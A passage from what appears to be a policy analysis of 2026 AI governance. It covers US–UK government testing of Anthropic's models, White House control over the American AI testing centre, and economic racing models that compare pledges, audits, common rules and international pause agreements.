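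The policy may not have been as settled as the official suggested. Both governments had tried to break the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June, and their institutes had jointly tested two models in 2024. The Americans may still have seen Fable 5 first, but the companies had not publicly described any rule about which government would see a model first.

Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. OpenAI is not publicly known to have withheld a model from UK AISI because of the request. An official in London confirmed Politico's report, and Henry de Zoete,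 UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

No known law required either company to agree. But after the June export order, Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse a request from the same government about foreign access.

The known loss is that UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its first customers used it. Nobody can say what it would have found, but the loss probably matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened safeguards after its earlier tests. If UK AISI gets a model a few weeks late, it can still find flaws in the safeguards, but attackers among the early users will have had those weeks to look for them too.

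The official's reason applies better to customers than to testers. If a new model can break into power companies, Americans have good reason to patch their systems before it spreads. But a few British government evaluators with controlled access add little to that risk, and they may find the flaw that would have let ordinary users attack those companies with the model. The White House could have limited UK AISI to secure facilities, or had the two institutes work at the same time, as they did in 2024.

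The request also put CAISI first, although its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. American testing capacity is larger than that budget suggests, because the National Security Agency runs the classified tests set up in June, but those tests measure hacking ability. UK AISI may be better equipped to test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control.

### Who directs CAISSI

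The White House had begun to restrict the American centre in June. In the week after Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said that officials had made the centre take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued its internal evaluations.

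Officials disagreed about the change. Some resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued that the centre should keep its powers. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, so the White House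 was not simply taking the agency from Commerce.

The Associated Press reported in early November that the White House arrangement was informal. In the story, which La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two anonymous former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead.

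By then the centre's director, appointed in May, had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its reports.

### The case for central direction

After June, the administration had a good argument for closer coordination. The Commerce Department's order had shut down Fable 5, although Anthropic said the department's own testers later thought well of the model's safeguards. If officials had consulted the people with the test results when drafting the order, they might have avoided the shutdown. A developer with a dangerous model also needs to know whom to contact. That summer it might have dealt with Commerce, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and at least two White House offices.

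Speed matters too, since a model that finds unknown flaws can do damage within days. Secrecy helps when test results describe attacks that still work, and developers may tell evaluators more if they trust them not to publish what they learn. Some people also told the Associated Press that placing CAISSI closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. This could also improve its access to models, because the centre cannot compel a company to hand one over, and companies find it harder to refuse the White House.

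### The case for independent testers

Critics fear that the White House could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. The office that receives the results also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, negotiates with allies, and influences which companies win government contracts. An official could delay an embarrassing report about a favoured company, or use a minor flaw against one out of favour. No such case is publicly known, but the halt to publication makes one harder to detect.

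Publication is useful for more than catching misconduct. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries affecting encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be right, but banks deciding how fast to replace their encryption can check the claim only if someone publishes the evidence.

Coordination also doesn't require control over findings. The White House could decide what to do about a model while the testers decide what they found and how much of it is safe to publish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and is Clayton's favourite comparison, began inside the Transportation Department. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. CAISSI has no comparable protection, because no law makes it permanent or gives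 its director a fixed term.

Outside auditors hired under the accord cannot fully replace government testing, because a company can limit what they see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester doesn't depend on the developer's fees, though it keeps that advantage only if officials can't suppress its results.

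The critics have a stronger case than the administration on findings but a weaker one on response. The request about British testing makes the problem worse, because an early second test by another government is an easy way to detect suppression. If CAISSI missed a serious flaw, or was told to keep quiet about one, UK AISI might find it before release. Under the American policy, the British evaluators start only after the Americans have finished.

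## What formal models predict for pledges, audits and binding limits

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for audits of six companies' safety controls but does not limit how fast they develop new models. Economists have modeled AI development as a race to study what such promises can achieve. In one recent model, developers go faster when safety work improves, which cancels part of the benefit. In the same model, a limit that only one company keeps does much less than the same limit on everyone. These models cannot show how large the real danger is, and some of their policy implications change when a foreign rival joins the race.

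### How a racing model works

Each developer divides its effort between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning a prize, such as market leadership, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone. A developer that cuts safety effort therefore gets all the benefit of its better chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100 (the numbers are invented). If both test their models carefully, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%, so each can expect 45. If one lab cuts its testing, its chance of winning rises to 60% and the risk of disaster to 15%. That lab can now expect 51 and the careful one only 34. If both cut their testing, their chances are even again but the risk is 20%, so each can expect 40. Each lab does better by cutting its testing, whether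 or not the other does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 45. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) applied this reasoning to AI and showed how the wish to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos (2021) compared two possible government responses, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), Han and colleagues found that both can reduce risk under certain conditions, but that only taxes can lead to overregulation, where society loses more innovation than the added safety is worth. The 2016 and 2021 papers appeared in journals, while the newer ones below are working papers or preprints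 that have not been peer reviewed.

### When expensive computing makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues studied a less direct policy, changing the price of compute, the computing power that developers buy. In their model, each developer spends some compute on performance and some on safety. The effect of a higher price depends on how quickly safety (α) and performance (β) improve with the compute spent on each, and on how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises (θ). If the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

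If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the compute for either purpose doubles its effect. When θ is 2, a developer that quadruples all its compute doubles its performance but halves its odds of avoiding a disaster, so a higher price for compute would make a disaster less likely. When θ is 0.5, the same increase in compute improves those odds by about 41%, so a higher price would make a disaster more likely. The paper does not estimate θ for frontier models, so a government that taxed chips to improve safety would be guessing which case applied.

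Subsidies can also backfire. A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safer because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety, but a small subsidy may only intensify the race. Subsidizing the more careful developer can also increase the danger if its rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. The result for very large subsidies also assumes the prize is fixed in size. A developer that earned more from every improvement would have reason to keep moving fast even without competitors.

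### What sets the speed of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the model most directly relevant to the accord. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result.

The model covers a future period of rapid progress that begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Each lab chooses a share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest.

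In the baseline, racing labs put half their compute into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability arrives, and in the model a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two thirds. But delay also exposes people to each dangerous AI system for longer. In the baseline, the benefit from added safety research is larger, so slower capabilities research is safer.

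Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the rate of catastrophe in each month. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75%. The labs settle at the research share where

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| V | The cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if every lab slowed down. It equals H′/τ, where H′ is the hazard added by a small rise in the research share and τ is the number of months that rise saves. | 0.0825, or 8.25% |
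| N | The number of labs | 3 |
| r | The monthly discount rate, or what a lab loses by waiting a month for its payoff | 0.25% |
| κ (kappa) | How strongly the market rewards an early finish. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. | 0.075 |
| π (pi) | The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If each lab is worth 1 without the prize, the prize is worth 3, so π is 3/(3 + 3). | 0.5 |

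If one of the three labs sped up and finished a month earlier, getting its payoff sooner would be worth 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to 35%, adding 2.5% to its expected payoff. If all three labs sped up this much, cumulative hazard would rise by 8.25%, but one lab runs only one of the three research programmes, so it would add a third of that, 2.75%. The gain and the loss are equal, so the lab has no reason to change its speed. Multiplying both sides by three gives Gan's condition, with 0.75% from discounting and shared danger and 7.5% from the contest for the prize.

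Under a common rule, all the labs move together, so none can get ahead, and the industry as a whole bears all the danger it creates. The condition becomes V = r, which means the labs should keep slowing down until another month of delay would remove only 0.25% of the hazard. Racing labs slow down only if another month would remove at least 8.25%, which is 33 times as much.

Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to match, so these numbers are not evidence that real labs race this hard. The condition is more useful for identifying the source of the pressure. If arriving first no longer helped a lab win, the labs would cut capability research to 0.33% of their compute and the risk would fall to 12%. If each lab instead bore all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would spend 3.1% and the risk would be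 33%.

The second case is roughly what would happen if liability law, which Jay Clayton wants to rely on, worked perfectly. In this model, the chance of catastrophe would still be one in three. Actual liability law would reduce the risk less, because nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe Gan has in mind.

The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

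### Pledges, audits and a common rule compared

The table gives Gan's results for the main policies.

| Policy | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Audits make safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Audits raise every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
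| Common rule that delays the end by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The lone lab almost stops its capability research, yet reduces risk by only 27% as much as the common rule would. Most of the lone lab's reduction comes from its own restraint. Gan's figures imply a risk of about 61% if the rivals had not slowed down at all, so their slowdown accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

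A short delay by one lab lowers the risk very little. Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026, modeled in the baseline as a small slowdown by one of three labs, would lower the risk from 75% to about 74%. That estimate leaves out the effect of Anthropic moving staff to safety work, which may matter more than the delay.

Audits do better than the pledge if they make every lab spend five times as much of its compute on safety, but nothing in the accord requires an increase of that size. Real labs would probably also speed up less than the model predicts. With 25% of compute going to safety and 75% to capability research, Gan's labs have none left to serve customers. They can do this because their payoff does not include revenue during the race, whereas real companies need customers to pay for their chips.

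The 6% risk under the common rule is just as unrealistic, because the period of rapid progress would last 69 months instead of 18. If governments accepted a delay of only a year, the risk would be 47%, not far below the 54% from a much larger safety effort. The case for a common rule over audits therefore depends on how long a delay governments would enforce.

The common rule reduces risk by less when the initial danger is smaller. When Gan starts from a 25% risk, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12%, the contest is no longer needed to explain the race, because impatience and shared danger are enough to push labs past the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume a race this fast.

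### Why better safety research speeds up the race

Suppose audits help safety teams learn more from the same compute. Less danger then remains, so each month of delay prevents less harm and V falls slightly below 8.25%. The other side of the condition hasn't changed, because the prize is as valuable as before and finishing early still helps to win it. The labs therefore speed up until the added danger brings V back to 8.25%.

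| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Compute spent on capability research in the race | Risk after labs speed up | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Twice | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

In the second row, better research alone would have lowered the risk by 12 points, but the labs' extra speed raises it by 3.1 points, cancelling 26% of that reduction. This loss does not keep growing in the last row, because the labs already put all their compute into capability research except the 5% that goes to safety.

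More productive safety research gives labs a reason to speed up, but it also makes each month of waiting more useful, which is a reason to slow down. The two effects nearly cancel at Gan's baseline, and above it the reason to speed up is stronger. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, labs race at 95% and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity from there to the baseline slows the race to 50%. If real safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, better methods could reduce the danger both directly and by slowing the race.

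### Developers that watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab takes its rivals' speeds into account but picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. The safe level of capability rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced firm exceeds it. The firms can race or pace themselves by staying at the safe level.

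The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate. In one of the paper's examples, the safe level rises at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits grow twice as strongly with its own progress as they shrink with its rival's. In this example, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the danger rate is below 0.5. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather slow down even against a rival that never does. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

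This gives a more hopeful account of pledges. At a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races loses about 1.5% of its expected profits, so it would not slow down. But if the rival also slows down once it catches up, the same restraint is profitable for both. A pledge could help by persuading a rival to expect restraint. Gan's model leaves out this kind of cooperation over time, because a lab with a fixed research share can't slow down later in return for a rival's restraint.

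Audits could also help firms learn of each other's progress sooner. A firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone notices, and when the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. A shorter delay could slow the race, whereas Gan concludes that the accord will not. But the accord as written may not shorten the delay, because its auditors report to a company's own board and nothing requires that rivals be told what the auditors found.

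Jensen and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu and others in which public knowledge of capabilities usually reduces risk, but not when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

The two models differ most on the effect of progress in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay within the safe limit can then grow faster and give up less by not racing. Gan's model has no safe limit. Danger falls gradually as knowledge grows, and each improvement beyond the baseline leaves less reason to wait. Nobody yet knows which model fits AI better. Fudenberg and Koh's applies if testers can say with confidence that a given level of capability is safe, but they seem unable to do so yet, judging by how vague developers' safety frameworks are.

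### Limiting speed and safety together

A regulator can prevent the loss from faster racing by controlling both speed and safety. Gan showed this for a single regulated lab in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The regulator sets the lab's compute shares, limits how much service customers lose, and sets a deadline for any new capability. The deadline stands in for a competitor that could overtake the lab if it waited too long.

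If the extra safety compute comes from customers and the lab spends most of it early, the risk falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. This is slightly lower than the 54% risk when labs quintuple safety effort in the race and are free to speed up. Early spending helps because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period.

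If a lab can use its research chips to serve customers as soon as the research is finished, delaying that research hurts customers a lot, and they lose less if the compute for safety work comes from customer services. If it can't, they lose less if some of that compute comes from capability research. A rule requiring labs to take compute from capability research would also be hard to enforce, since an inspector may not be able to tell it from safety research.

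Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both a maximum risk and a maximum delay. The two promises can conflict. In the racing model with safety effort fixed at 5%, a common rule that delayed development by at most a year could not bring the risk below 47%, so officials who also promised a maximum risk of 10% would have to break one of the promises.

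### What a foreign rival changes

Clayton objected that other countries would carry on during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds such a country to the same model. The country starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Much of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes.

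The domestic common rule does badly against this rival. Labs that spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research lose the lead after about 13.6 months. If the leading country must stay ahead with a fixed research share and 5% of compute on safety, its best option is to spend 2.5% on capability research. The worldwide risk is then 57%, compared with 80% if both countries race. Spending 5% on capability research and 25% on safety lowers the risk to 41%. A common rule therefore still helps, but much less than it does without a rival, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 6%.

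The wrong rule could increase the overall risk. A monthly limit on risk lowers the risk from the leading country's own labs from 75% to 65% but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%. Such a limit barely slows development while models are weak and slows it most when they are strong. A rival with less safety knowledge and no restraint can then catch up when models are already highly capable. A limit on the compute used for research avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

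An agreement between the two countries would help more. If both pause for a year and continue safety research, the worldwide risk falls to 27%. These figures hold only if the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes development, perhaps because it can then protect the rest of the world. After a two-year pause, the risk is 7% under that assumption and 79% if each country remains dangerous until its own development is complete.

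The agreement also has to stop either side from cheating. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch a secret programme before it overtakes the other country, and the inspections must cost each country less than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the required number of detections per month is 0.383 (a measure of how tempting it is to cheat) divided by the number of months a cheat would need to catch up. At the start, catching up would take 12 months, so the required rate is about 0.032 detections per month. The countries are willing to pay for a rate of up to 0.056.

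But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheat could catch up. After two years, catching up would take only 5.7 months, and the required rate would be 0.067, more than either country would pay for. In the example, the agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

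If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. In the domestic race, better safety research gave labs a reason to go faster, but here the agreement already limits speed, so extra safety makes staying in it more attractive.

Gan chose the countries' gains and losses for illustration, and they imply milder dangers than the rest of the model does. If they are set to match the model's own risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a new race would be so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than respond, and the other side would know this.

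### Official mistakes and companies that care about safety

The regulators in these models don't favour particular companies, punish critics or act on a misunderstood test result. Commerce officials may have done the last of these when they restricted Fable 5. Misjudging how strict a common rule should be would do limited damage in the domestic race. If officials allowed 10% of compute for capability research instead of 0.06%, the risk would be 52%, still lower than with one lab's near-total restraint. Choosing the wrong kind of rule is more dangerous, as the monthly risk limit shows, and so is making the rule too strict when a foreign rival is close. Enforcing the rule against only one company would bring little more benefit than a pledge.

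Gan's racing model also has no separate stage for public release, so it can't be used to assess the American orders and requests of June 2026, which restricted access to finished models. By its logic, holding back a release would slow the race only if it also slowed the company's internal research.

None of the racing labs in the model values human survival for its own sake. A lab that did would take into account more of the danger it creates, much like the labs in Gan's calculation that bear all the danger from their own research. If every lab valued survival this way, the risk would be about 33%, lower than with any of the audits or a one-year common delay. That is still more than five times the risk under the full common rule, because even labs that value survival would want to win. If only one of the three labs valued survival, it could do no better than the pledge, which leaves the risk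 at 57% even if that lab almost stops its capability research.
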